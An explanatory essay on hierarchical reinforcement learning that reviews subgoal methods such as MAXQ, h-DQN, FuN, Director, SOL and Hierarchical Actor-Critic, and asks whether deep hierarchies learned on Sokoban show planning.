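# Can deep subgoal hierarchies be learned by reinforcement learning from scratch, and what do they show about planning?

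## What is a subgoal hierarchy, and what counts as planning?

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that split a long task into shorter ones. A subgoal hierarchy is a stack of decision rules. Each rule picks an intermediate target for the rule below it, and the lowest rule picks the actual moves. Most work has used two or three levels. Pastukhov (2025), in *Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks*, described a six-level hierarchy that learned the puzzle game Sokoban from scratch, and concluded that "deep recursive goal decomposition can emerge purely from learning". Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "emerge" means, and what it would show about planning depends on what counts as planning.

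### Reinforcement learning and long tasks

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses what to do in a given state. Learning means adjusting the policy so that it collects more reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The quantity to maximise is

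G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and the discount factor γ is a number below 1.

The horizon is the number of steps ahead over which an action's consequences matter. Long horizons make learning hard partly because discounting shrinks distant rewards. With γ = 0.97, a reward 100 steps further off counts for about 5% of an immediate one. Rewards are also often sparse, so the agent receives nothing until it finishes the task. An untrained agent with four possible moves has more than a trillion different sequences of 20 moves to try, and most of them give it nothing to learn from. Even after a success, it has to work out which of its many earlier actions contributed. The Gradient's *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, an introductory essay, links how hard learning is to the length of the path, because information about the reward has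 to spread backwards along it.

### Nested choices

People rarely face this problem in full, because they don't decide things one muscle movement at a time. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives the example of a traveller going to a distant city. The traveller decides whether to go at all, then whether to fly or drive, then whether to take a taxi. Calling the taxi involves finding a telephone and dialling each digit, and lifting the receiver involves individual muscle contractions. Each choice covers a longer stretch of time than the choices nested inside it. Treating a whole stretch of behaviour as a single choice is called temporal abstraction.

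Sutton and his co-authors turned the idea into a formal object, the option, which has three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent may start the option;
- a policy, which selects actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

For "call a taxi", the initiation set might be the states in which a telephone is within reach, the policy would cover the dialling and talking, and the option would end once a taxi was on its way. An ordinary action is an option that lasts one step. A policy can select options the same way it selects actions, so one option can call others, and a designer can nest them to any depth.

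Using options shortens the effective horizon. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), says that a sequence of hundreds of primitive steps may reduce to a handful of decisions about options. Credit for success then passes through far fewer decisions.

A goal-conditioned policy, which is closely related to an option, takes a target as input as well as the current state. A single network can therefore learn to head for the airport, the station or the hotel, depending on which target it receives. This makes goal-conditioned policies well suited to a subgoal hierarchy, in which the upper level outputs a target, called the subgoal, and the lower level takes it as input. The depth of a hierarchy is the number of policies it contains, including the one at the bottom that outputs primitive actions.

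Recursive decomposition splits a task into smaller tasks of the same form and then splits those by the same procedure. For example, a journey from London to Kyoto splits into journeys from London to Tokyo and from Tokyo to Kyoto, and each of those splits the same way. A decomposition can be nested without being recursive, since dialling a telephone number is part of the trip but is not a smaller journey. In Pastukhov's claim, "recursive" means that a problem of getting from one board position to another becomes two problems of the same form.

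A hierarchy is also never necessary. Klissarov and colleagues point out that primitive actions alone can always express the best possible policy, and that a badly chosen set of options can rule that policy out. A flat agent, which has a single policy and no built-in levels, could therefore in principle do anything a hierarchical agent does. The argument for hierarchy is that it can help an agent learn faster and with less data and computation, but even this benefit is uncertain, since discovering a good hierarchy can take more data and computation than solving the problem without one. So when a hierarchical agent solves a hard puzzle, its success does not by itself show that the puzzle required a hierarchy.

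### Sokoban and Boxoban

Sokoban, Japanese for "warehouse keeper", is a puzzle game that Hiroyuki Imabayashi created in 1981. The player walks around a grid of walls and floor squares and pushes boxes onto marked storage squares. The player can push only one box at a time, and only into an empty square, and cannot pull boxes.

The game is hard because the player cannot pull boxes. To push a box out of a corner, the player would have to stand inside a wall, so a box in a corner stays there for good. If the corner is not a storage square, the level is lost, although the player can keep moving and pushing the other boxes. Two boxes side by side against a wall are stuck in the same way. The player may therefore not notice a mistake on the fifth move until the eightieth, when the last box has nowhere to go. In Rubik's Cube, by contrast, the player can reverse any turn, so a bad one only wastes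 time.

Sokoban is also hard in a formal sense. *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (Culberson, 1997) shows how to build levels that simulate a computer. Such a level has a solution if and only if a given machine with a finite memory tape halts and accepts its input. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. "Complete" means that Sokoban belongs to this class and that every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into Sokoban. A method that solved all Sokoban levels quickly could therefore be used to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

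This result concerns levels of unlimited size, whereas machine learning experiments mostly use Boxoban, a set of small levels from DeepMind. Each is a 10x10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outer ring is wall, which leaves at most 64 squares, so a player and four identical boxes have at most about 38 million possible arrangements. An ordinary computer can search all of them. The large levels of the classic game have a much larger search space, about 10⁹⁸ against 10¹⁹ for Rubik's Cube, and solution lengths between 97 and 674, according to a slide from a University of Alberta talk, *Sokoban* (1999). Boxoban is interesting because an agent must handle levels it has never seen without trying every arrangement.

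The set is big enough to test this. *An investigation of Model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2018), the notes to the released levels, lists 900,000 "unfiltered" levels for training, 100,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing, plus a medium set of 450,000 training and 50,000 validation levels and a hard set of 3,332. DeepMind made the levels for *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), which explains that the medium and hard sets came from filtering the original distribution by how well an agent did on each level. The unfiltered levels, on which Pastukhov trained, are therefore the easiest of the three kinds. The 2019 paper uses Sokoban to study planning because a program generates each layout, so an agent cannot simply memorise which action goes with which picture. Irreversible wrong moves also penalise an agent that acts before looking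 ahead, which the paper gives as another reason.

Two groups may both train agents on Sokoban but set them different learning problems. Pastukhov describes the game as a classic case of sparse reward, where the agent is rewarded only for finishing the puzzle. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) also rewarded partial progress. Their agent, trained on Boxoban levels, received +1 for each box pushed onto a target, −1 for each box pushed off one, +10 for completing the level and −0.01 for every step. Any comparison of how much two agents learned "from scratch" has to allow for differences like these.

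### What counts as planning

In everyday use, planning roughly means working out what to do before doing it, but researchers have disagreed over how to recognise it in a machine. One tradition defines it by mechanism. Sutton and colleagues define planning in reinforcement learning as using a model of the environment to compute how good different states are, and improving the policy accordingly. A chess program that looks ahead through a tree of moves meets this definition. The definition excludes model-free agents, which are trained without any explicit model of how their environment responds, so no experiment could show that they plan in this sense.

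Guez and colleagues thought this definition too restrictive because it would exclude a network trained to copy a planning program's choices almost perfectly, only because the network does no explicit look-ahead. They proposed judging planning by behaviour instead, and named three signs of an agent that plans: it generalises to new situations drawn from a vast space of possibilities, it learns from relatively little data, and it does better when it has extra time to think before acting.

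The trouble with a behavioural test is that something other than planning might pass it. An agent that has picked up thousands of rules of thumb ("keep boxes out of corners", "fill the far target first") could generalise well across Sokoban levels and never consider a future move. Bush and colleagues raise this worry about earlier evidence, and their own definition sits between the mechanical and the behavioural one. They take a plan to be a sequence of potential future actions, and hold that an agent is planning if it

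1. forms plans,
2. evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
3. is influenced by them when it acts.

The agent needs no explicit model for this. It has to predict consequences somehow, and how it does so is left open.

Each condition excludes something that might otherwise pass for planning. The rule-of-thumb agent fails the first because it only ever picks the next move. An agent that recites a stock sequence of twenty moves has a plan of sorts, but if it would recite the same sequence into a dead end, it fails the second because it has not evaluated anything. The third excludes a network that contains information about its likely future moves but doesn't use that information to choose them. An observer could read a "plan" out of such a network that is only a by-product. To test for the third condition, a researcher has to change the plan inside the agent and see whether the behaviour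 changes with it.

This definition seems the most useful of the three for judging hierarchies, because it can apply to agents built in very different ways and makes clear what evidence would count against a claim. However, it covers only what Bush and colleagues call decision-time planning, which happens while the agent is choosing what to do. Some systems search through many possible futures during training, then choose each move in play with a single pass through their networks. The search in training does not count towards the three conditions. Such a system can meet them only if something in it still forms and evaluates plans when it faces a new level after training.

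The three conditions also do not require more than one level, so a flat agent could meet them all. A hierarchical agent could fail them if its top policy picked "go to the airport" out of habit and each policy below it also acted out of habit. Evidence that an agent has a hierarchy is therefore not enough to show that it plans, or vice versa.

### Three senses of "emerge"

A hierarchy emerges from learning when training, rather than the designer, produces it. But a hierarchy has several features, and training may produce some of them while the designer supplies the rest. At least three of these features should be considered separately.

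The content of the subgoals is what each level sets as the goal for the level below. In the traveller's case, it is the choice of the airport rather than the bus station as the next destination. If content emerges, the agent learned from experience that airports are useful, without being told.

When to set a new subgoal is a separate question. The traveller might set one on reaching the last, on hearing that the flight is cancelled, or every hour. In the options framework, this timing depends mostly on the termination condition. Klissarov and colleagues note that designers often fix this condition in advance, for example by ending every option after a set number of steps, because learning all the parts of many options at once is a very large search problem. The agent can then learn which subgoal to choose next, but not when to choose it.

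Hierarchies also differ in depth, the number of levels of decision they contain. There might be two levels between "visit the city" and a muscle contraction, or ten. The definition of an option does not include the number of levels, so a method could learn every part of every option and still leave depth entirely to its designer. Pastukhov calls the number of levels in his system "a hyperparameter set by the user", which means a setting that someone chooses before training starts.

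A reasonable test for each of the three features is whether it could have come out differently in training. If the program fixes the spacing between subgoals at the same value on every level of the game, then training did not produce the spacing, however well the agent plays. If the subgoals differ from puzzle to puzzle and nothing in the program specifies them, then learning is the best explanation of their content. It can therefore be true that only one of the three features emerged from training.

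The test is easiest to apply when the levels are separate pieces of a program, because anyone can see in the code what the designer fixed. A hierarchical system can also be a single network, with options or goals present only implicitly in its parameters. In that case, the designer has not specified the content, timing or depth of any subgoals. All three could in principle emerge, but a researcher has to find them inside the network before claiming that they did.

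## How do learned subgoals differ from hand-designed ones?

Designers of hierarchical agents differ most in how much they tell the agent about what makes a subgoal useful. Some define every subtask in advance, while others supply only networks and a training rule and let the agent form its own subgoals. To see what training contributed, it helps to ask what the upper level outputs, what the lower level is rewarded for, and what the designer had to know about the task beforehand.

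### A task hierarchy written by hand

In MAXQ, a method first published in 1998, a programmer writes the whole hierarchy. Dietterich (2008) explains it in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* with a taxi on a 5x5 grid that has four marked squares: red, green, blue and yellow. A passenger waits at one marked square and wants to go to another. The taxi can move one square in any of four directions, pick the passenger up or put the passenger down. It loses 1 point for each action and 10 for an illegal pickup or putdown, and it gains 20 for a delivery.

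The programmer defines four subtasks. Root is the whole job, Get fetches the passenger, Put delivers the passenger, and Navigate(t) drives to the marked square t. For each subtask the programmer also specifies when it ends, which other subtasks or actions it may call, and how desirable its possible end states are. Root can call only Get and Put, for example. An upper level's output is therefore the name of a subtask, such as Navigate(red). The agent learns which of the permitted calls to make in each state, using the equation

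Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here Q is the total reward expected from subtask i if it calls a in state s. V is the part earned while a runs, and C, the completion value, is the part earned afterwards, until i ends. If a is itself a subtask, V(a, s) splits in the same way, and so on down to single moves.

Suppose the taxi is one square south of red, where a passenger is waiting to go to blue. Root calls Get, Get calls Navigate(red), and Navigate(red) calls the action North. The move north has a reward of −1. It also completes Navigate(red), whose completion value is therefore 0. Get still needs a pickup, which has a reward of −1, so its completion value is −1. Root then needs seven moves and a putdown, each with a reward of −1, and earns 20, so its completion value is 12. The value of the position is −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10.

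Splitting the value this way helps because each subtask can ignore whatever does not affect it. Navigate, for instance, can ignore the passenger's destination. A flat learner stores 3,000 values for this problem, one for each of six actions in 500 states. MAXQ needs 14,000 if every subtask tracks the full state, but only 632 if each ignores what is irrelevant to it. Dietterich also tested a harder version, in which moves sometimes went in the wrong direction and passengers sometimes changed their destination. With the smaller tables, MAXQ reached the best policy its hierarchy allowed in about 40,000 steps, and the flat learner took roughly twice as long to do as well. With the full tables, MAXQ converged more slowly than the flat learner. Dividing the task into stages therefore sped up learning here only when the programmer also knew what each stage could ignore.

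The hierarchy also limited the agent. The flat learner eventually did better than strict MAXQ, which was slow to respond when a passenger changed destination. Dietterich addressed this by gradually letting the agent interrupt a subtask and choose again from the top of the hierarchy. Mistakes in defining subtasks can cause worse problems. In another example, a robot has to cross from a left room to a goal in a right room. If the programmer defines the right-room subtask as complete when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room, the robot will often walk back out through the nearest door. The top level then sends it in again, and the robot loops forever.

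### A learned choice among given goals

Dietterich hoped that later research would automate most of the programmer's work. In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) automated some of it with h-DQN, a two-level agent tested on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb down ladders and pass a skull to fetch a key, which is worth 100 points, and then open a door for another 300. An untrained agent almost never reaches the key. DQN, a standard flat agent of the time, scored 0.

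Kulkarni and colleagues built a custom detector that picks out objects on the screen, such as ladders, doors and the key. The upper level chooses one of these objects and passes its location to the lower level. The goal stays in place until the character reaches it or the episode ends. The lower level earns only an internal reward for reaching the object, while the upper level learns from the game's score. The lower level first practised on randomly chosen goals for about 2.3 million steps, and then both levels trained together for another 2 million. By the end, the agent was scoring around 400 points per episode, enough for the key and the door, and was choosing the key as its goal much more often than at the start.

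The agent therefore learned the order of its goals through training, while the designers supplied the objects and the assumption that reaching an object is what counts. That assumption suits Montezuma's Revenge but would be much less useful in Sokoban, where walking up to a box achieves little and progress depends on where the box goes next. Kulkarni and colleagues listed automatic discovery of objects among the things the agent still needed to solve all of Montezuma's Revenge.

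### Subgoals drawn from experience

An agent can do without a list of objects if it builds its subgoals from states that it, or some other agent, has already reached. Kim, Seo and Shin (2021), in *Landmark-Guided Subgoal Generation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, do this for simulated robots with a method called HIGL. In its maze tasks, the upper level outputs a displacement from the robot's current position, such as two units left and one up. The lower level's reward is higher the closer the robot's movement comes to that displacement. Since most displacements lead nowhere useful, HIGL guides the upper level as follows:

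1. It samples states the robot has visited, choosing some because they lie far apart and others because they are novel.
2. It joins these states, the current state and the final goal into a graph, and estimates the distances between them from what the lower level has learned.
3. It finds the shortest path to the final goal and takes the first sampled state along it.
4. It penalises the upper level for subgoals that are not close to a point a short way towards that state.

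Kim and colleagues call the sampled states landmarks. Pastukhov uses the same word differently, for a full board state that a network predicts.

In a maze where a four-legged robot got no reward for moving closer to the exit, HIGL succeeded 65.1% of the time, compared with 17.6% for HRAC, an earlier method that keeps subgoals nearby but does not favour novel ones. In both methods, subgoals were x and y coordinates for the robot, a goal space the designers had defined in advance. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of choosing subgoals well within a good goal space, but does not test whether an agent could have found that space. For a task in which a robot arm pushes an object, the designers chose a different space, with three coordinates for the tip of the arm and three for the object.

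In Sokoban a useful subgoal usually has to cover all the boxes at once. Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues (2021), in *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*, therefore make each subgoal a complete board state. Their method, kSubS, uses successful games by an earlier search-based agent to train a network to predict the board k moves ahead, with k = 4 in the main Sokoban experiment. A second network learns to estimate how far each board is from a solution. To solve a new level, a search program repeatedly takes the most promising board found so far, generates up to four subgoals from it, and keeps those the player can reach. The lower level has no reward in Sokoban because it does not learn. It tries short sequences of moves until one produces the subgoal.

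Czechowski and colleagues compared this with the same kind of search over single moves, on levels with four boxes:

| Board size | Boards examined | Single-move search | kSubS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12x12 | 50 | 15% | 66% |
| 12x12 | 5,000 | 83% | 93% |
| 20x20 | 50 | 2% | 46% |
| 20x20 | 5,000 | 58% | 77% |

The subgoals helped most when the search was short. kSubS also outperformed the agent whose games it had learned from, solving 89% of the 12x12 levels after examining 1,000 boards, compared with 78%. The board counts leave out those that the lower level tried on the way to a subgoal, but trying them took less than 1% of the running time.

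Many of the subgoals were poor. On 10x10 boards, which are small enough to compute exact distances, a little over 65% of the proposed boards were closer to a solution than the board they started from. Another 17% were further away, and 5% were unsolvable. kSubS can tolerate this because its search can abandon a bad branch and go back to an earlier board. An agent that acted on every proposal would lose the level the first time it followed an unsolvable one.

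Czechowski and colleagues suggest that longer jumps help because the distance estimates are noisy. Among similar boards that were equally far from a solution, the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.43, while one step of real progress changed the estimate by only 1.34 on average. Four steps of progress are easier to distinguish from the noise. However, the designers had to choose the number of steps, and they needed successful games to train on and an exact simulator of Sokoban. *Fast and Precise* (2022) describes a follow-up, also tested on Sokoban, that adjusts the planning horizon instead of fixing it.

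### Subgoals in a learned space

Predicting a complete Sokoban board is practical because the board is small and exact. A robot's camera image contains far more detail, most of it irrelevant to the task, so some agents set subgoals in an internal representation that they learn.

The division of labour in these agents goes back to *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992), which trained a hierarchy of managers and sub-managers on a maze at several resolutions of space and time. The hierarchy explored more efficiently than a flat learner. One of its principles was reward hiding, in which a manager rewards a sub-manager for obeying it, whether or not this satisfies the level above the manager. A command need not mean anything to a sub-manager at first, because it acquires meaning during training through the behaviour it comes to produce.

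Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, brought this idea to deep learning with an agent called FuN. Its upper level, the Manager, converts each observation into a vector s and outputs a direction g in which that vector should change over the next c steps, with c = 10. The lower level, the Worker, gets an internal reward of

r = (1/c) × Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), summed over i = 1 to c

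The cosine is 1 when the vector has changed in exactly the direction that the Manager set i steps earlier, and −1 when it has changed in the opposite direction. The Manager learns from the game's score. When a stretch of play goes better than expected, training moves the Manager's output towards the direction in which the vector changed.

On Montezuma's Revenge, two of the subgoals FuN learned were in roughly the same places as the ladder and the key that Kulkarni and colleagues had supplied by hand. FuN went on to explore several other rooms and scored up to 2,600 points. The overlap in subgoals is good evidence that training can find subgoals a person would also have chosen.

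It is less clear how much the Manager contributed. Vezhnevets and colleagues relaxed reward hiding and let the Worker learn from the game's score as well, so it could have learned part of the task without the Manager. When they removed the score from the Worker's reward, performance fell. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that giving task reward to the lower level raises doubt about whether the upper level helps. It also says that FuN showed no clear benefit over a flat baseline, which seems too harsh. The best FuN agent scored seven times as high as the other agents on the game Frostbite, although flat agents did better on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien.

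Hafner and colleagues' own agent, Director, provides a cleaner test. It learns a world model, a set of networks that use 1,024 numbers to summarise what the agent has seen and predict how that summary will change. Choosing 1,024 numbers directly would be very hard for the upper level, so another network compresses the summaries into codes of eight symbols, each with eight possible values. Every 8 steps, the upper level picks a code, and a decoder expands it into a target of 1,024 numbers. The lower level is rewarded only for bringing the agent's current summary close to this target. The upper level receives the task reward plus a small bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

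Hafner and colleagues tested Director on a four-legged robot in four mazes, with a first-person camera and a reward only while the robot touched the goal. Director learned to solve all four, while a flat agent built on the same kind of world model solved only the smallest. Director's exploration bonus might explain the difference, so they also ran Plan2Explore, a flat agent with an exploration bonus, and it learned none of the larger mazes. In another test, agents had to step on coloured pads in the right order. With six pads, Director learned the sequence and Plan2Explore failed completely. The lower level of Director never received the task reward in these tests, so its progress on the task must have come from the goals the upper level chose.

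In Director, the content of the subgoals emerged from training, but Hafner and colleagues fixed the interval between subgoals at 8 steps and the depth of the hierarchy at two levels. They also painted the maze walls in different colours to help the robot work out where it was. More recently, *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a system that explicitly searches a learned space for actions whose predicted outcome matches an encoded image of the goal, and that plans at several timescales.

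### Sensitivity to the goal space

A goal space that looks reasonable can still stop a hierarchical agent from learning. Dwiel, Candadai and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Policy Learning is Sensitive to Goal Space Design*, tested this with a simulated robot arm. They started from a goal space known to work, the x, y and z coordinates of the target, and introduced flaws that a learned space might also have. They then trained a single-level agent and a two-level Hierarchical Actor-Critic agent.

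Dwiel and colleagues found that rotating the axes by 45 degrees made no difference to either agent. A little random noise (a standard deviation of 0.01, when anything within 0.1 of the target counted as success) slowed the single-level agent but hardly affected the two-level one. When they added a fourth coordinate that was always zero, the single-level agent learned as well as before, but the two-level agent, which had converged after 10 epochs of training without it, did not converge after 100.

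They think the extra coordinate made the upper level's task much harder, because the robot can never change that coordinate and so can't reach almost any of the four-number targets the upper level might output. To test this, they removed the coordinate from the goals given to the upper level but left it in the upper level's output, and the agent still failed in all ten trials. They also tried penalising unreachable subgoals, and training the upper level as if it had output whatever the lower level actually achieved, but neither was enough.

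This matters especially for learned spaces, because a network that learns a representation before it knows the task may well include features the task does not need. Director's short codes reduce the problem, since its decoder learns from states the agent has visited. Designing the space by hand does not remove the problem. *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (2021) reports that, with simulated walking robots, the best features for the goal space differed significantly from task to task. A hierarchical agent's success on one task may therefore partly reflect a goal space that happened to suit the task.

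### Readability, reliability and transfer

| System | Upper level outputs | Lower level learns from | Designer supplies | Training supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAXQ | Name of a subtask | Task reward, plus a value for how the subtask ends | Subtasks, permitted calls, end conditions | Which call to make in each state |
| h-DQN | An object on the screen | Reaching the object | Object detector, the "reach" relation | Order of goals, how to reach them |
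| HIGL | A displacement | Closeness to the displacement | Coordinates that define a goal, interval | Which points to aim for, how to reach them |
| kSubS (Sokoban) | A board k moves ahead | Nothing (it searches) | Solved games, exact simulator, k | Likely next boards, distance estimates |
| Feudal learning | A command | Obeying the command | The managerial levels | Which commands to give, how to obey them |
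| FuN | A direction in a learned space | Following the direction, plus task reward | Two levels, 10-step horizon | The space, the directions, how to follow them |
| Director | A code for a learned state | Closeness to the decoded state | Two levels, 8-step interval | The space, the goals, how to reach them |

Subgoals are easiest to interpret when a person has defined them. An observer who sees MAXQ call Navigate(red) knows where the taxi is heading, and can check a kSubS subgoal by looking at the board. FuN's directions are much harder to interpret. Vezhnevets and colleagues had to search later game frames for the ones that best matched each direction. Director's subgoals are easier to interpret than FuN's because its world model can turn them into images. In one maze, the images showed a purple wall, then the reward object, then the brown wall behind it. Hafner and colleagues suggest that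 people could use such images to investigate failures, or sometimes to intervene. But a still image cannot show everything a subgoal may encode, such as speed. Even a clear subgoal does not explain why the upper level chose it.

Hand-designed systems are also easier to prove things about. Dietterich proved that MAXQ converges to a policy in which each subtask does the best it can, given how the subtasks below it behave. The proof takes the programmer's definitions as given, so it does not rule out the looping robot. kSubS gains reliability from its exact simulator, but this also means it does not work in environments where an action can have more than one outcome. In learned spaces, the lower level may find ways to earn its reward without doing anything useful. Hafner and colleagues found that an ordinary cosine reward would encourage Director's lower level to stay near the zero point of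 the space, where a tiny movement in the right direction could satisfy any goal. They changed the reward so that the vector's length had to match as well as its direction.

Transfer can mean that the agent reuses something it has learned or that the designer reuses the method. In MAXQ, Get and Put share a single Navigate subtask, so the taxi learns to navigate once and uses that skill for both, but a new kind of task needs a new hierarchy. kSubS also works on Rubik's Cube and on proving inequalities, but needs fresh training data for each. Director used the same settings for mazes, Atari games and robot control, but had to learn each task anew. FuN comes closest to reusing learned subgoals. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained it on Atari games with every action repeated four times, then removed the repetition and continued training. On every game they tried, the transferred agent outperformed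 agents trained from scratch, which suggests that some of what the Manager had learned about where to go still applied after the effect of each action had changed.

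## Why have most learned hierarchies stopped at two or three levels?

h-DQN, HIGL, FuN and Director each have two levels, and there is an obvious reason to want more. Suppose each policy makes at most ten decisions before control returns to the level above. Two levels can then cover 100 steps, three can cover 1,000 and six can cover a million, although no policy ever has to learn a sequence longer than ten. The difficulty is that the levels have to learn together, and changes in one level affect what the others can learn.

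### Options that collapse

A designer could specify almost nothing and train every level on the task reward alone. Option-Critic (2017) does this for two levels. It learns each option's policy, when each option ends and which option to choose. According to *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), Option-Critic helped mainly with transfer to new tasks and did not clearly improve on a flat agent on the original task.

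Training this way can produce a hierarchy in which one level effectively makes all the decisions. A flat policy can be as good as any hierarchical one, so the task reward doesn't stop one option from learning the whole task, which leaves the upper level with nothing useful to choose. The options can also shrink to a single step, so that the upper level in effect picks every action. The task reward does little to keep the options long, because an agent that can switch options at any time can do everything that an agent committed to finishing each option can, and can also react sooner when something changes.

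Henaff and colleagues designed a two-level method, SOL, whose options did not shrink. Its upper level picks an option and how many steps to run it for (2, 4, 8 and so on). Running an option once for eight steps earns the upper level almost the same reward as running it twice for four, and a training bonus for varied choices keeps the upper level from settling on the shortest length. Each option also has its own reward. They tested SOL on NetHack, a dungeon game in which successful episodes often last 10,000 to 100,000 steps. One option earned reward for raising the score and another for regaining health, while the upper level earned reward only for the score.

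After 30 billion steps, SOL scored higher than the flat agents, including one that received both rewards directly. A version with the same two levels but only the task reward did no better than the flat agents, so the hierarchy helped only when the options had useful rewards of their own. A designer does not always have to supply these rewards. On two small NetHack-style tasks, Henaff and colleagues kept the task reward for one option and rewarded the others for reaching states that a classifier could tell apart. This agent learned more slowly than the one with designer-supplied rewards but ended up performing about as well.

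Speed has been another obstacle. Hierarchical agents are awkward to train in parallel because copies of the agent run different policies with different rewards at the same time. On NetHack, SOL processed 43,000 steps per second, compared with 75 for Option-Critic and 55 for HIRO, another two-level method. At HIRO's speed, 30 billion steps would take about 17 years. Earlier hierarchical agents typically trained on only millions of steps, which may have been too few to show what they could do. But more data also helps flat agents, which solved every maze in an existing set after enough training. Henaff and colleagues had to design a harder maze to see a difference. In that maze, SOL succeeded about 70% of the time and the other agents never did.

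### Levels that learn at the same time

Many hierarchies avoid collapse by rewarding the lower level for reaching its subgoal, whether or not this helps with the task. They then face non-stationarity, which means that the same choice has different results at different points in training. Suppose the upper level of a walking robot sets a doorway as the subgoal. Early in training the robot falls after one metre, so in the upper level's experience, choosing the doorway results in a fall. A million steps later the robot can walk and the same choice gets it to the doorway, so the upper level's old experience is now misleading.

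*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) identifies two causes. As a lower level learns, its policy changes, and it also adds random noise to its actions to explore. Both affect every level above, so the top of a tall hierarchy has the least stable experience to learn from. A designer can avoid this by training one level at a time from the bottom up, as some earlier methods did, but this can slow learning.

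Upper levels also set subgoals that the lower level cannot reach. If any state can be a subgoal, most subgoals will be too far away or impossible to reach, as happened when Dwiel and colleagues added a fourth coordinate to their robot arm's goal space. The lower level then fails whatever it does, and the upper level learns little about which subgoals would have been useful.

HIRO (2018) handles non-stationarity by changing the subgoals stored with old experience. For each stored stretch of behaviour, it compares several candidate subgoals and keeps the one most likely to make the current lower level take the same actions. Suppose the robot stumbled to the left when its subgoal was the doorway. If the current lower level would move that way only for a subgoal on the left, HIRO replaces the doorway with a subgoal on the left. The upper level's experience then matches the lower level's current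 behaviour, but Levy and colleagues point out that the upper level may be unable to learn anything meaningful until the lower level becomes competent.

### Hierarchical Actor-Critic

Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) trains each upper level as if the levels below it were already perfect. The policies are nested, and every subgoal is a complete state. Each policy has at most H attempts to reach its goal before control returns to the level above. Each attempt earns 0 if it reaches the goal and −1 if it doesn't, so the best policy reaches its goal in the fewest attempts.

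Levy and colleagues illustrate the training with a toy robot that has two levels and H = 5. The robot starts at s₀ and has to reach a flag. The upper level outputs a subgoal, g₀. The lower level takes five actions, misses g₀ and ends up at s₁. If the upper level stored that choosing g₀ leads to s₁, this would stop being true once the lower level improved.

HAC instead stores a hindsight action transition, which replaces the subgoal the upper level chose with s₁, the state the robot reached. A perfect lower level given s₁ as its subgoal would also have reached it, so the transition stays valid however the lower level changes. It also gives the upper level examples of how far the robot can get in five actions. The robot then continues through s₂, s₃ and s₄ to s₅ without reaching a subgoal or the flag, and HAC stores each stretch in the same way.

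So far every reward is −1, so neither level has an example of success. HAC therefore adds hindsight goal transitions. These use hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the agent reached as if it had been the goal. If s₅ had been the upper level's goal, its last choice would have succeeded and earned 0. If s₁ had been the lower level's first goal, its fifth action would have earned 0. Each level now has at least one success to learn from after every sequence of actions, even when the robot fails at its real task.

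Hindsight actions only involve subgoals the robot has reached, so the upper level learns nothing about more distant ones, and its network may overestimate their value and start to output them. HAC therefore tests some subgoals (30% in the experiments). During a test, the lower levels follow their current policies without exploratory noise. If they miss the subgoal, the upper level gets a penalty of −H. In the example, the upper level sets an ambitious subgoal g₂ from s₂, the robot gets only as far as s₃, and the penalty is −5. Five failed attempts also add up to a reward of −5, so a reachable subgoal should not look worse than an unreachable one.

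The main types of stored experience in the example are:

| Level and type | From | Action stored | Ends at | Goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Upper, hindsight action | s₀ | s₁ | s₁ | flag | −1 |
| Upper, hindsight goal | s₄ | s₅ | s₅ | s₅ | 0 |
| Upper, subgoal test | s₂ | g₂ | s₃ | flag | −5 |
| Lower, ordinary | s₀ | joint torques | after 1st action | g₀ | −1 |
| Lower, hindsight goal | after 4th action | joint torques | s₁ | s₁ | 0 |

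Subgoals that a perfect lower level could reach, but the current one cannot, receive both penalties and favourable hindsight experience. HAC stores a hindsight action after every subgoal but a penalty only after a failed test, so the favourable experience usually outweighs the penalties. The upper level therefore tends to choose routes that work now without ruling out those that may work later.

### One, two and three levels compared

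Levy and colleagues compared agents with one, two and three levels on grid worlds and four simulated control tasks: balancing a pendulum, moving a robot arm to a target, walking a four-legged robot to a target, and walking it through four rooms. On every task, three levels did better than two, and two did better than one. The one-level agents also used hindsight relabelling, so that technique alone does not explain the differences. Levy and colleagues averaged results over 50 trials in the grid worlds and at least seven in the control tasks. HAC was the first method to learn three levels together in tasks with continuous states and actions. With two levels, it also did much better than HIRO on the three control tasks where they compared the two methods.

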